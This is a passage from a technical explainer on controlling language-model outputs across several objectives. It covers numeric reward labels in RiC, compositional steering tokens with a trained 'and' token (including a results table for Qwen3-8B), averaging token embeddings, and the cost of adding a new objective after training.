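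Yang and colleagues support their view of numeric labels with an experiment on a single reward. The model obtained higher rewards when prompts requested them, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it may be able to extrapolate to larger ones. But neither this experiment nor their tests of self-generated data, the conversion rule and model size compared finer labels with coarser ones, so none of them isolates the effect of finer labels.

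The test of the conversion rule does give weak evidence against extrapolation. The versions with targets of 1.7 and 4.0 at equal weights performed very similarly, although a model that extrapolated well should have reached clearly higher rewards with the second. The evidence is weak because the objectives may conflict too much for any response to reach the higher target. Still, the result suggests that raising the target brings little benefit on these tasks.

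The limit on level tokens also depends on where the developer cuts the scale. If scores are normally distributed, responses in the top 1% would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.40 for the top 20%. A token for the top 1% would still have 1,600 examples in a dataset of 160,000 responses. Further rounds of self-generated data can also raise the level the top token represents, as happened in Quark. A model with a short list of levels can therefore still improve, but users can't request a level above the top one on a fixed list.

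A researcher could test the claim directly by training three RiC models on the same responses, with scores rounded to tenths for one, whole numbers for another and five levels for the third. Requesting the top score from each model and comparing the results would show whether finer labels raise the rewards achieved.

### Combining separately trained tokens

Numbers have an advantage with new profiles because a model can reuse the parts of a numeric profile. Tokens can also be reused this way if a developer trains one for each behaviour and the model learns to combine them. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, using 15 behaviours that a program can check, which cover the answer's language, length in words, number of sentences and use of capitals.

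The language model stays frozen throughout, and training adjusts only the new embeddings:

1. For each behaviour, the model receives a prompt with an instruction in words, such as "Answer in Spanish". It then receives the same prompt with a new token in place of the instruction. Training adjusts the token's embedding until the two versions give similar probabilities to the words of an answer.
2. The behaviour tokens are now frozen as well. A further token, "and", goes between two of them, and training adjusts it in the same way to match a prompt with both instructions.

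A second term in the loss keeps the "and" embedding at right angles to the behaviour embeddings, so that it doesn't resemble any one of them. The researchers trained it on pairs of behaviours from different categories, using only 11 of the 15 behaviours and holding back the other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences).

The table gives the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that satisfied every requested behaviour. A combination counts as new if it includes at least one of the four behaviours left out of the "and" token's training.

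| Method | Two behaviours, familiar | Two behaviours, new | Three behaviours, familiar | Three behaviours, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in words | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Behaviour tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Tokens joined by the trained "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
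| Trained "and" plus instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

The trained "and" token clearly helped, and it worked with three behaviours even though it had been trained only on pairs. New combinations scored lower partly because the requests were harder. For example, title case conflicts with German spelling, which capitalises all nouns. Worded instructions lost more accuracy on new pairs.

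With this model, tokens beat instructions by about five percentage points on new combinations, but for the seven other models compared, the difference on new pairs was at most 3 points in either direction. The order of the tokens also mattered with three behaviours. On Qwen3-8B, the best order of the same tokens was on average more than 20 points more accurate than the worst.

The combinations were new only in the sense that the "and" token had not been trained on them, since every behaviour had its own trained token.

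### Combining is different from setting a strength

An answer can fully meet both a request for German and a request for 70 to 90 words. Ada's and Ben's profiles differ from these requests because they trade humour against helpfulness. Joining their tokens with "and" would ask for an answer that fully suits both profiles, rather than one halfway between them.

Separate length tokens stand for 50 to 70, 70 to 90 and 90 to 120 words. If the model could produce intermediate strengths, a developer might train only the first and third tokens and get the middle band from them. Radevski and colleagues instead trained a token for the middle band and tested whether it combined with behaviours from other categories.

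Averaging two embeddings is one way to attempt an intermediate strength. In the toy network from the section on binding, the chance of a joke was 90 per cent with Ada's token and 10 per cent with Ben's. An even average of their embeddings gives 50 per cent, and three parts Ada to one part Ben gives 75 per cent. Averaging makes the control continuous, as in the methods that feed weights into the model as vectors.

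A real network may respond less smoothly than the toy one, because it never trained on the points between the two embeddings. Even the toy network, with a 50 per cent chance of a joke, would answer some questions with a joke and others with plain instructions, while a user who wants an even balance might prefer a helpful answer with some humour every time. A token trained for even weights could learn to produce such answers, provided that the data contain enough of them.

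### Adding an objective after training

Suppose Ada and Ben's developer later wants to control brevity as well. UC-MOA's utility functions take one input for each objective, so the developer has to train a new library of functions. The program then has to score every response for brevity and choose each response's profile again, and the developer has to fine-tune the language model again. The old tokens can't simply be used alongside the new ones, because their utility functions don't account for brevity.

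Adding a third objective also requires new training when the labels are numeric. RiC's prompt gains only one marker and one score, but the model must learn from responses labelled for all three objectives. Yang and colleagues say that RiC can include more rewards with little overhead beyond longer prompts. Their three-objective experiment supports this for rewards included from the start, but they don't test adding a reward to a model that has already learned two. MOC needs another reward model and another output to estimate future rewards. Its weights must still sum to one, so the number of possible labels, with weights in steps of 0.1, rises from 11 to 66.

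Separate behaviour tokens are easier to extend. With the method of Radevski and colleagues, the developer adds a behaviour by training one new embedding, leaving the model and the old tokens unchanged. The four held-back behaviours were in effect a test of this, and the "and" token worked with them without further training.

However, the new token is trained to match the same model's response to an instruction in words. It can make a behaviour easier to combine with others, but it does little to help the model do something it can't already do on request. The "and" token was also trained to join requests that an answer can usually satisfy together, whereas making an answer brief may make it less helpful. Adding a "brief" token next to Ben's profile token would not specify how much help he would give up for a shorter answer.
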